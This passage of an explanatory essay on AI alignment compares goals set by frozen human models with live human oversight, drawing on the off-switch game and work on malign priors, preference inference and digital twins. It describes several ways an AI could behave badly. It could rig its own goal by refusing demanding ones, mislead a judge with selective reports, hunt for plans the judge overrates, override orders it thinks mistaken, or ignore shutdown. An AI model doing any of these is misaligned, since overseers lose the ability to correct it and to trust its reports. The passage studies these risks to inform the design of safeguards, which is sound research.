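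Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar idea called direct learning. The AI treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and uses what people tell it as evidence. It can't change that fact, so under assumptions like the earlier ones, its only incentive to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. If it knows that the user in the gridworld is trustworthy, it goes straight to her to learn what to collect. This improves on the AI that accepts correction only when it happens to meet her.

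An AI can get more informative evidence about the intended reward in unpleasant ways, such as interrogating the user against her will. It also needs a rule that connects the evidence to that reward, such as how likely people are to say "diamonds" if they really want diamonds. The AI never observes the intended reward, so it can't check this rule against experience, and the designers have to supply it. If they get the rule wrong, the AI may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative, so the owners' words have less effect on a goal that the AI can't alter.

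Defining the goal as a mathematical fact helps only if the AI actually has that goal. Developers have to train the AI with scores calculated on a machine, and it may learn to pursue those scores instead. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's proposal worried that even an AI with the right goal might use up the universe's resources if the calculation needed that much computing power.

### Influence without contact

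No one can change a mathematical fact, but the fact that defines the goal may depend on what the AI is like. In Christiano's preferred version, the emulated person, H, can watch a simulation of the AI before choosing a number. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, objected that this might let the AI influence H's choice, even though the two never meet.

Suppose H can return either a demanding goal or an easy one. The AI would achieve 60% of the demanding goal, producing an outcome worth 10 by H's values, or 100% of the easy goal, producing an outcome worth 3. If the AI did nothing, the outcome would be worth 0.

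If the AI would work on either goal, H sees this in the simulation and returns the demanding one, so the AI scores 0.6. If the AI would refuse to work on the demanding goal, H may decide that 3 is better than 0 and return the easy one, so the AI scores 1. The AI's disposition to refuse has made its goal easier, although it never sent H a message. This resembles what Armstrong and colleagues call a riggable process, except that the AI influences the outcome through a prediction instead of a physical cause.

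The AI would do this only if it took such predictions into account when choosing how to act. Some theories of rational choice recommend taking them into account, while others count only physical consequences. Designers could try to build an AI that considers only physical consequences, but then it might not respond to H's number at all, and Christiano's preferred version relies on that response.

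Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, replied that the AI can't control a computation that takes no input from it. He compared this to keeping an AI in a box, except that here the people are inside and have to keep the AI out. The computation should take no input at all. H should avoid running the AI for the same reason that H should avoid running any other unsafe AI.

This defence requires a lot of restraint from H, who may have an unlimited computer and strong reasons to simulate whole worlds for company or research. Some of those worlds could produce dangerous AIs. QACI has a similar weakness, because each imagined day takes place in an imagined world full of other people. A critic suggested that one of these people might build an AI devoted to making paperclips, which could realise where it was and write the answer file itself. Leake wondered whether a thousand copies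 of the user could check one another's answers, but admitted that such an AI could probably hack the copies too.

The defence also has a drawback, because if H can't look at the AI, H has to write a goal for a system H has never examined. Christiano expected the people inside the computation to let the AI in once they were powerful enough, since they would control it by watching it.

Nesov then said that the AI is supposed to affect the final score, since that is what it means to pursue a goal, but should not affect the people who decide how to calculate it. Dai thought the people inside might treat this restriction as a safety precaution and drop it once they understood enough theory to do so safely. If he is right, the protection depends on them correctly judging whether they understand enough.

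### Blackmail of the people inside

Another participant claimed to have found a serious new argument against Christiano's proposal, and said Christiano agreed it was serious. He didn't publish the details because the forum discouraged discussion of "basilisks", hypothetical AIs that threaten people who think about them. But he said there was only one obvious way to combine basilisks with Christiano's proposal.

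The combination probably works roughly as follows. While considering possible AIs, H thinks of one that would cause enormous suffering unless H returned the goal that AI prefers. H only needs to work out that the AI would make this threat, not receive a message from it. So a computation that takes no outside input could still be blackmailed if H thinks about the blackmailer in enough detail.

The usual answer to blackmail is a firm policy of never giving in, since there is no point in threatening someone who will certainly refuse. Such a policy is hard to state exactly, because H would have to distinguish a threat from an ordinary hard bargain, and one participant doubted that anyone could define the difference. Another replied that blackmail could affect any AI whose opponents can make binding threats, not just Christiano's proposal, and that nobody yet knew how to describe a stable situation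 in which blackmail doesn't benefit the blackmailer.

A more hopeful reply was that the people inside could notice any danger that people outside had noticed, and could refuse to bargain with anyone until they knew how to do it well. On this view, the AI outside is the greater worry. If its designers gave it a poor theory of decision-making, it might lose a bargain with another agent and effectively stop working on the goal that H was supposed to define.

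*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that designers would probably fail if they tried to prevent all this by making the AI unable to think about distant superintelligences. The AI would notice a strange gap in its thinking, which its creators had apparently left to protect it. But an enemy that had already corrupted the AI could have left the same gap and made it look like the creators' work. The AI would have reason to remove the block to rule this out, and its safety would then depend on defences it had designed itself.

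### Identifying the right person from data

Proposals that define a goal by one person's judgement must also identify that person. Christiano's 2012 proposal relies on a search through brain data, and QACI relies on a search for the user's file. If the search finds something else, the other protections will protect the wrong judgement.

Ordinary ambiguity should shrink as data accumulate, since a model that confuses two people will eventually predict something only one of them would do. Christiano later described a kind of wrong answer that more data might not eliminate, because it deliberately fits all the data until a false prediction would be useful.

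His argument concerns the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction also known as the Solomonoff prior. The method considers every possible computer program and gives a program that is L bits long a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards the programs that contradict the data so far and predicts the next item by averaging over the rest:

P(next | data) = (weight of programs that fit the data and predict "next") / (weight of all programs that fit the data).

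*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how this could go wrong when the data come from a person. Someone spends a year thinking in a sealed room, and people outside use the method to predict their conclusion. One program that fits the data models the person's thinking. Another simulates a distant universe where intelligent beings evolve. These beings guess that someone is using the method to make an important decision, so they reproduce the real data exactly, then replace the person's conclusion with their own message.

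Both programs have the same record of success, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long and the hostile one is 990, the hostile one gets 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight.

A program containing a whole civilisation could be shorter than the honest program, because it only has to contain the rules of a universe and its starting conditions, from which the civilisation develops by itself. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, whose few simple rules can produce very complicated patterns. The honest program must also specify where in our universe to find the person in the room, which makes it longer.

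Wei Dai compared the two lengths in a simplified case where both universes have the same physics. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, which quotes him, they come to

real world: K(physics) + K(our starting conditions) + K(location of our planet)

simulation: K(physics) + K(their starting conditions) + K(location of the simulation),

where K is the length of the shortest description. If these totals are about equal, a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of our planet could outweigh the real one.

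*Changing my mind* moves from scepticism to accepting that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. However, the hostile civilisation would have to meet many conditions. Its universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late moment takes more bits to specify. The beings must care about influencing other universes, have a lot of spare computing power and perhaps coordinate with rivals who are trying the same thing. The hypothesis also becomes less likely each time an important decision passes without interference. The essay concludes that the universal prior probably isn't hostile in practice.

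Another objection is that no computer can calculate the universal prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside one of its programs therefore can't use it either, or simulate anyone who does. It is then unclear what it means for them to search for universes where someone is using it. Defenders might answer that both the beings and the people using the prior would rely on approximations, but then they need to show that the argument still works for those approximations.

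Limiting the length and running time of the programs would make the method computable. A commenter on *Changing my mind* favoured this because the method's total error would exceed that of the best efficient program by at most a fixed amount. Another commenter replied that limiting total error doesn't help when some errors matter far more than others. A hostile program can predict correctly until a crucial decision, then make a single false prediction. A limit on running time would also tend to exclude an exact model of our universe, because simulating it takes an enormous amount of computation.

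*Some problems with making induction benign* also questions whether penalising slow programs would work, because the hostile program may not need to simulate a universe step by step if it can work out by abstract reasoning what the beings there would do. Another suggestion is to give more weight to worlds whose decisions have larger consequences, because our real planet could influence more of the universe than a simulated copy. But designers would need to know beforehand which parts of the universe matter, and hostile beings could exploit any mistake in the measure.

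A commenter on that essay observed that the same danger arises when an AI learns a person's goals by watching what they do, and suggested a partial defence. A hostile hypothesis becomes less probable whenever an observation contradicts it, so it has to agree with the true one nearly all the time. The AI could therefore give little weight to the periods on which the surviving hypotheses disagree. It would probably learn what the person is trying to do in the near future but not what they ultimately want. That could be enough for helping with the next step of a project, but not for defining a goal that is supposed to settle everything afterwards.

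Leake recognised a similar danger in QACI. The formula might accidentally look for the user's files in the wrong place and produce nonsense. An adversary might also fill the part of the universe it controls with fake files that are very easy to find. The adversary could be a remote civilisation, or the AI itself if a fake user would give it an easier goal.

QACI prefers the earliest suitable copy of the file, which is a reasonable defence against the AI because the AI starts only after the real day is over. This protects less well against beings elsewhere, who may have made their forgeries earlier. A critic argued that in a large enough universe, someone will be faking the whole scenario for every file the user could have generated. Leake wasn't confident that the unique file would prevent this, and suggested using cryptography to tie the answer to a randomly generated key. A wrongly located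 user still gets a vote, so forgeries can affect the AI's choice even if they don't outnumber the real user.

The universal prior can't be computed, so any real system would have to approximate it. Christiano thought that one kind of neural network, in which each step of the computation needs its own separately learned parameters, was probably safe from hostile hypotheses. It is much less clear whether other approximations would be safe, particularly ones powerful enough to model a person thinking for a year.

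## What errors does a fixed human model lock in?

A fixed human model can lead to a bad outcome even if all the protections work, so that nobody tampers with the stored model, the search for the right person succeeds, and the AI aims at exactly what the model favours. The person may have been mistaken, the model may not match the person's judgment, or the world may have changed since the designers froze the model.

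| Kind of error | Example at the hospital | How someone could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the person | The ethicist believed a harmless skin condition was contagious, so she kept patients who had it off shared wards | New evidence contradicts her, her answer changes when someone rewords the question, or someone raises an objection she can't answer |
| Error of the model | She put frail patients first, but the model learned to put old patients first | The model and the ethicist disagree about the same case |
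| Error of time | The hospital opens a ward for dying patients, which none of her rulings covers | Staff meet a case unlike any in the record |

Noticing an error doesn't correct it. The hospital's staff may all agree that the snapshot is wrong while the AI goes on following it.

Errors also become harder to diagnose over time. If the ethicist disagrees with the model five years after the freeze, the model may have misrepresented her from the start, or she may have changed her mind. Designers can tell which only if they tested the model against her judgments when they froze it.

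### Errors of the person

A person's judgement can be wrong because of bias, ignorance or a moral mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Researchers can find a bias like this by changing the irrelevant detail and checking whether the answer changes. People usually discover ignorance when somebody learns the missing fact. Moral mistakes are harder to find, because no measurement settles a moral question and nearly everyone may share the mistake.

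The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1958 whether they approve of marriage between Black people and White people. These are some of the results, from Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) and Gallup's earlier reports:

| Year | Adults who approved |
|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% |
| 1978 | 36% |
| 1997 | 64% |
| 2013 | 87% |
| 2021 | 94% |

In 1958, 94% of U.S. adults disapproved of marriage between Black and white people, according to Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958*. If designers had frozen the judgement of a randomly chosen adult that year, they would almost certainly have frozen disapproval. An AI using that frozen model in 2021 would still have counted such marriages as bad.

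Using snapshots of several people would not have helped much, because even a hundred people chosen at random would nearly all have agreed. Waiting a while before taking the snapshot might not have helped either. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* reports that more people disapproved of such marriages than approved until 1983, 25 years after the first poll.

A change in polled opinion isn't always an improvement. Most people today would say the majority of 1958 was wrong, but for moral reasons, not because the numbers went up. Gallup also interviewed different people each time, so we can't tell from the results how many individuals changed their minds and how much of the shift came from younger people replacing older ones. This matters for proposals that rely on one person thinking for a long time, because a society can change its view even if few of its members change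 theirs.

A snapshot also preserves the designers' choice of question. Polls on interracial marriage from 1965 and 1968 seem to contradict each other, but Gallup explains that one asked whether it should be a crime and the other asked whether people personally approved of it. Someone might disapprove of a marriage and still think the law should allow it, so an AI that knew only about the disapproval could not tell what that person thought the law should be.

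### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can't work out what a person is really trying to achieve from her behaviour alone, however much of it the AI observes. Designers therefore can't keep the ethicist's biases out of the model just by having the AI watch what she does, infer her goals, and pursue them.

They describe a person as a pair. A reward function, R, represents what she wants. A planner, p, represents how she turns what she wants into behaviour, including all her biases and lapses. Her behaviour, π, is the result:

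p(R) = π.

The AI sees only the human's behaviour, π, and has to recover the reward function, R. But for any reward function, some planner produces π. In the simplest case, the planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.

Suppose the ethicist always gives the last free bed to the sickest patient. Each of these explanations fits:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The sickest patient gets the bed | She picks the option that best achieves what she wants |
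| The sickest patient goes without | She picks the option that worst achieves what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit |
| To do exactly what she does, mistakes included | She always succeeds |

All four predict the same rulings, so seeing a thousand more rulings would not help an AI choose between them. If the AI believed she wanted the sickest patient to go without, and was better than her at getting results, it would turn the sickest patients away. If it believed she wanted to do exactly what she does, it would treat each of her biases as something she values.

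Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that this doesn't help. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

The reversed explanation needs only a few extra instructions, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanations based on habit and on a perfectly satisfied ethicist are probably simpler still, because they add almost nothing to a description of what she does. A sensible explanation has to specify which of her rulings were mistakes, how strong each bias is and when it operates.

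Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are among the simplest, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated. They also apply an earlier theorem, which shows that if the AI can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them is half the worst possible loss.

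People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. An AI needs these assumptions too, and designers have to supply them because it can't learn them from observation. For example, designers might assume that choices a person makes after careful thought reveal her wishes better than hasty ones.

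Asking the ethicist which of her rulings were mistakes would provide more evidence, but it wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed how people reported their own values, and in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

The result concerns inferring what a person wants, which is harder than predicting what she would say. A digital twin can predict the ethicist's answers without separating her wishes from her errors, but then it repeats the errors. Designers can check the twin's predictions against her real answers, but they can't similarly check a reward function inferred from her behaviour, because every candidate fits that behaviour.

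### How closely language models imitate particular people

The best-known attempt to simulate many individuals dates from 2024. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money, and repeated the tests two weeks later. In the revised version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 receives information about a participant and has to answer as that person would. These are its results on the General Social Survey, with some comparisons:

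| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched the participant's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts such as age and party | 60.4% |
| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

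The simulation with both sources did about 92% as well as the participants' own second attempt. Always choosing the most common answer, which ignores individual differences, did about 75% as well. The simulation therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the second attempt, which is a fairer measure.

The interviews and surveys didn't help the simulation predict choices in the economic games. Its average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by an average of 0.21. The simulated players also remained more rational than the real ones. A good record of someone's opinions may therefore be a poor guide to what they do when they have something to lose.

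Other studies found less individuality. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared twins with "empty personas" in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, using people from the Twin-2K-500 project. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so answering 6 instead of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Full twins scored 0.748, twins with only demographic facts 0.746, empty personas 0.734 and random answers 0.629.

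Peng and colleagues also measured how well twins distinguish one person from another by calculating, for each question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The average was about 0.20. It was lower for political questions and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, which includes many moral questions. Twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views, so frozen twins of a whole population would represent some groups better than others.

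Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can have a good accuracy score while capturing little of the person. They divide each answer into two parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's deviation from it.

In all four public datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, always predicting the average was more accurate than the language models' predictions, which accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations.

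Some of a person's deviation is noise that no model could predict. To measure it, Ahn and colleagues used a dataset in which people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Roughly 61% of the variation in deviations was stable. Most of that was specific to the question rather than a general habit of giving high or low answers. For example, one person may like jazz more than most people but dislike coriander. The language model recovered about a tenth of this stable, question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

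More information about the person helped only a little. In the data from Peng and colleagues, the share of variation explained rose from 0.1% with no personal information to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. Training models on people's answers made the predictions vary more realistically across the population but capture less of what was particular to each individual. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) similarly cautions that a simulation can match a group's results without reproducing its members' answers.

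These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose best simulation beat always guessing the most common answer by more than 13 percentage points. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues gave the model people's answers to other questions from the same survey, but removed closely overlapping ones. Ahn and colleagues also found much better results on questions about support for policies than on other kinds of question. Twins seem to do best on opinions close to those already on record, and an AI's plans may raise questions unlike any that people have already answered.

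People with unusual views are especially hard to copy. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tested whether models could fill in a 60-question personality test from someone's social media posts. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of each trait than for people at the extremes, and adding more posts didn't reliably reduce the error. If designers chose the ethicist because she noticed problems that others missed, her twin might lack that ability.

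### Cases the person never considered

A perfect copy of the ethicist's standards can still become wrong if the world starts to contain things those standards leave out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions a single omission can make the outcome arbitrarily bad, even if the rest is right.

In their model, a state of the world, s, is a list of L quantities that a person values. Her utility, U(s), increases with each quantity. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with each quantity. Once the resources are fully used, more of one quantity means less of another. The AI's objective includes only some of the quantities, and the AI eventually maximizes that objective.

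The theorem is about the possible states whose utility is at least some level u. If the set of these states is bounded for every u, then optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push utility below any chosen level, provided an omitted quantity can fall far enough. Roughly, the set is bounded if any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. The converse also holds, so if the set is unbounded for some u, this outcome is not guaranteed.

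The proof starts from the state that scores highest on the AI's objective among all possible states worth at least u. If the omitted quantity can still fall, the AI can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something the objective counts. The new state then scores higher than every state worth at least u, so an AI that keeps raising its objective must end up in a state worth less than u.

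As an example, suppose the hospital has 24 nurses for emergency care, surgery and the care of dying patients. The ward for dying patients opened after the designers took the snapshot, so the AI's objective counts only emergency care and surgery. Doubling the nurses on any ward is worth one point, which makes the true value

U = log₂(emergency nurses) + log₂(surgical nurses) + log₂(nurses for the dying).

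The objective leaves out the last term. The hospital overstaffed the new ward at first, and the AI begins to move nurses away from it:

| Emergency | Surgery | Care of the dying | AI's objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 6.64 | 8.64 |
| 11.5 | 11.5 | 1 | 7.05 | 7.05 |
| 11.95 | 11.95 | 0.1 | 7.16 | 3.84 |
| 11.995 | 11.995 | 0.01 | 7.17 | 0.52 |

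The AI's first changes improve the hospital. By the last row, the dying patients share a few minutes of one nurse's shift, and the AI has given up more than three points of true value to gain 0.01 on its objective. Nothing in the objective would make it stop, and the true value would keep falling without limit as the staffing approached zero.

The outcome also depends on how far the omitted quantity can fall. In the example, if the law required at least four nurses on every ward, the AI would have to stop at a true value of 8.64, which is better than where it started.

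The theorem covers only objectives that ignore something completely, so it wouldn't apply to a snapshot that gave the dying some weight but too little. It also applies more directly to a reward model with a fixed list of concerns than to an emulated person, who might think of the new ward when asked. And it assumes that the AI keeps optimising for as long as possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) mentions the theorem alongside other work on limiting optimisation as a protection against flawed objectives.

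### What happens if people can update the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person inspect the world at regular intervals. After each inspection, she can keep the objective, replace it or switch the AI off. Without further assumptions, this doesn't guarantee any benefit. Before the first inspection, the AI might destroy a huge amount of something the objective omits for a tiny gain in something it includes, so the only safe choice is to switch the AI off immediately.

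They get a better result by assuming that the AI is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources and gives up an omitted good only to increase a counted one. At each inspection, the person writes an objective that counts the goods where a few more resources would currently help most. As long as the world doesn't change too much before the next inspection, every improvement in the objective is also a real improvement.

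At the hospital, an extra nurse is initially worth most in emergency care and surgery, so it is right to start with the objective that counts only those wards. Once each ward has eight nurses, another nurse would be equally valuable anywhere. The person would stop the AI at that point, when the 24 nurses provide the highest true value they can. This objective therefore works well if someone reviews it in time, although it ruins the hospital if it stays fixed.

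The result requires the AI to change the world slowly compared with how often people review it, and not to obstruct the reviews. It also assumes that the person in the model knows exactly what she values and that the AI can't mislead her. It therefore supports updating as a remedy for omissions, but it leaves out manipulation, which is the main reason for using a snapshot.

A fixed objective would also be safe in this model if the AI left every uncounted quantity unchanged. It would then not be allowed to move nurses off the new ward. But the AI would have to recognise and protect things that nobody had told it about, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. They show that combining this restriction with regular updates to the objective can lead to the best possible state, if the person chooses the right goods to count each time.

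### Can a snapshot correct its own mistakes?

The main reply to these problems is that designers can freeze the starting point of a deliberation instead of its conclusions. The emulated ethicist could then revise conflicting rulings and consider new kinds of ward before any hospital opened them.

Christiano's 2012 proposal depends on this. He would let the deliberation continue until it could be expected to have settled on a stable answer. The person would separate her own wishes from her biases as she noticed her mistakes, using assumptions she already shares with other people. Nobody else would then have to make that separation, which Armstrong and Mindermann show can't be done from behaviour alone.

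This addresses errors of the person and, to some extent, errors of time, but it helps much less with errors of the model. If the emulation differs from the ethicist in some basic value, further thought may make it more consistent in pursuing the wrong value. A digital twin that recovers a tenth of what distinguishes a person from others would be a poor starting point.

Supporters reply, as they do about blackmail, that the people inside can notice any danger their critics can. Those people could isolate part of the process, watch how it behaves and shut it down if it goes wrong. A critic called this an almost fully general way to hand every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. Some dangers occurred to only one or two people, and someone else might not think of them in time. A person inside might recognise a danger only after altering herself so that she no longer cares about it. Including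 more people would bring in more ideas, but also more ways for a group to go wrong.

The two sides moved closer to agreement on what to do beforehand. Designers may not need a complete theory of human values if they can first give the person enough of the important warnings to work out the rest herself. Nobody has shown which warnings would be enough.

### Three objections to relying on deliberation

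**Early mistakes may grow.** A person who wrongly trusts an argument may use it to judge the next one. Whether this matters depends on how easily she can recover. Suppose that in each round of thinking, someone who is right has a chance a of making a serious mistake, and someone who is wrong has a chance b of correcting it. After many rounds, the probability that she is wrong approaches

a / (a + b).

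If a is 1% and b is 10%, this is about 9%, whatever she believed at first. But if a mistake also damages her ability to notice it, so b is only 0.1%, the probability is about 91%. These numbers are invented, and real thinking is much less regular, but the example shows that more time helps only if people correct mistakes more readily than they make them.

A stable answer may also depend on how the ethicist reached it. Christiano himself has suggested that people may have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, and that these could develop differently depending on the order in which people reflect on them. Two copies of the ethicist might read the same books in a different order and settle permanently on different goals. That each had stopped changing her mind would not be evidence that either was right.

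**Isolated people may change in ways nobody would endorse.** An emulated person, or a group of copies, would live for a very long time in conditions that no human has experienced. Social pressure could push a small group towards extreme views with nobody outside to object. Critics point out that people today understand the pressures they live under far better than those inside such a setting. No experiment comes close to testing how people would change under these conditions.

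Designers could require a final answer that the original person would accept. But someone who disapproved of interracial marriage in 1958 might well have rejected the view that most Americans held in 2021. A check strict enough to stop her values from being corrupted could also stop them from improving. Designers could instead ask her to approve each small step, as in the Alignment Research Center's chain of delegates, but a series of steps she accepts can lead to an answer she would have rejected at the start.

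**No new evidence comes in.** Thinking can uncover contradictions and consequences, but not facts that the person has no way to infer. Suppose someone takes a homeopathic pill to get well. If she already knows about trials in which such pills failed, she may eventually see that taking it doesn't serve her purpose. But if researchers run the first trial after the scan, she can't work out the result by thinking. The same applies to experience. If some Americans changed their minds about interracial marriage because they got to know an interracial married couple, a person reasoning alone from the attitudes of 1958 would have missed what persuaded them.

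An unlimited computer could let the modeled person simulate some of the experience she lacks, but a simulation built on false beliefs about people may just confirm them. The designers could send her real evidence instead, but if the AI selected that evidence, it could again influence her conclusions.

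## When does live human input do better than a fixed model?

Whether to rely on live human input or a fixed model depends mainly on how often each would be wrong about the plans the AI proposes. A simple game about switching an AI off can be used to compare the two.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would let a person switch it off. The AI wants whatever the person values, but it is uncertain how much the person would value the result of an action it is considering. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to stop it.

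Suppose the hospital AI has a plan to reorganise the wards. There is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 by the ethicist's values and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. She can tell which, but the AI can't.

| What the AI does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Asks a judge who is always right | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

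Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person about a plan is never worse than the AI's other options, because she will stop the plan only if it is harmful. Asking is strictly better if the AI thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

Real judges make mistakes. If the ethicist is wrong with probability p, whether the plan is good or bad, then

value of asking = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 20 × p = 6 − 14p.

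When p is 10%, asking is worth 4.6. When p reaches 3/7, or about 43%, asking is worth nothing. Above that, the AI would do better to switch itself off.

The more confident an AI is, the more accurate the person judging its plan must be for asking her to be worthwhile. If the plan has a 95% chance of being good, acting without asking is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5p, where p is the chance that she is wrong. Asking is therefore better only if p is below about 9.5%. Acting without asking is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an AI that is confident for bad reasons will ignore people it should listen to.

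They also derive a formula for an AI whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with the better of its other two options, the AI gains this much by asking:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here E[π′] measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow a plan as the plan's value rises, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules what the AI would have done alone. Asking therefore helps most when the AI is very uncertain and her decisions depend closely on the plan's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

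Making the AI extremely uncertain about what people want doesn't solve the problem, because the AI then can't tell which plans to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this drawback grows with the number of plans to choose from.

### A manipulated judge and an outdated one

The formula 6 − 14p can also illustrate the choice between a living judge and a snapshot. The error rates below are invented.

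| Judge | Error rate, p | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Living ethicist, not manipulated | 10% | 4.6 |
| Living ethicist, reading the AI's selective reports | 30% | 1.8 |
| Living ethicist, thoroughly misled | 50% | −1.0 |
| New snapshot, judging ordinary plans | 15% | 3.9 |
| The same snapshot ten years later | 35% | 1.1 |
| New snapshot, after the AI has searched for its mistakes | 50% | −1.0 |

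In this illustration, the living ethicist judges better than the snapshot if manipulation adds less to her error rate than copying errors, age and search add to the snapshot's. A new snapshot judges better than an ethicist who reads selective reports, but not after ten years.

The AI in the off-switch game aims for a good plan, so it has no reason to mislead the judge, unlike an AI that is trying to win approval. The table therefore covers the designers' choice of who must approve the AI's plans. The AI itself might prefer the judge who is easier to fool.

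Search also makes bad plans more common among those the judge sees. If the AI looks for plans that the judge overrates, perhaps only 10% of its proposals will be good. Asking is then worth 1 − 19p, where p is the judge's error rate, so it is worth −0.9 even if the judge is wrong only 10% of the time. A snapshot is more vulnerable to this search than a living person, unless the AI has an accurate model of her to practise on.

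A living judge's error rate can also fall. Users complained about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The ethicist might similarly learn to ask for the complaints that the AI's reports leave out.

### Should an AI obey someone who makes mistakes?

If the ethicist is sometimes wrong, an AI that understands what she wants might do better by ignoring some of her orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives an order at each step and a robot that can follow it or do something else. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how many patients it helps and how long they wait. The person knows the weights, but the robot must infer them from her orders. She makes mistakes at random, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

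A robot that always obeys the ethicist repeats all her mistakes, but one that infers the weights can recognise some of them. For example, if she has put the sicker patient first in 99 similar cases, the robot may treat the opposite order in the hundredth as a slip. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its average estimate of the weights does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and that it should always obey only if the person never makes mistakes. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the right orders. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

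These results assume that the robot knows every feature the ethicist cares about. In simulations, a robot that was missing some features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose the ethicist gives a bed to a man who isn't very ill, because he has nobody at home to look after him. If the AI's model doesn't include home circumstances, the AI will conclude that she made a mistake and give the bed to someone else. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better than one that always obeyed.

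Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect a missing feature. At first it obeys every order and checks whether the features it knows about could explain each one. Suppose one plan would treat fewer patients, another the same number and a third more. If only the number of patients mattered, the best plan would be the first or the third, so an order to choose the second suggests that the person giving it cares about something else. If the robot finds too many orders like this, it keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

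Some methods of inference are also safer than others. A robot that uses the preference weights that make a person's orders most probable will choose the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone she is, whereas the theoretically optimal robot may not. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should favor obedience while the models remain unreliable.

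### When the AI misunderstands the correction

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make an AI ignore an order to shut down. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows.

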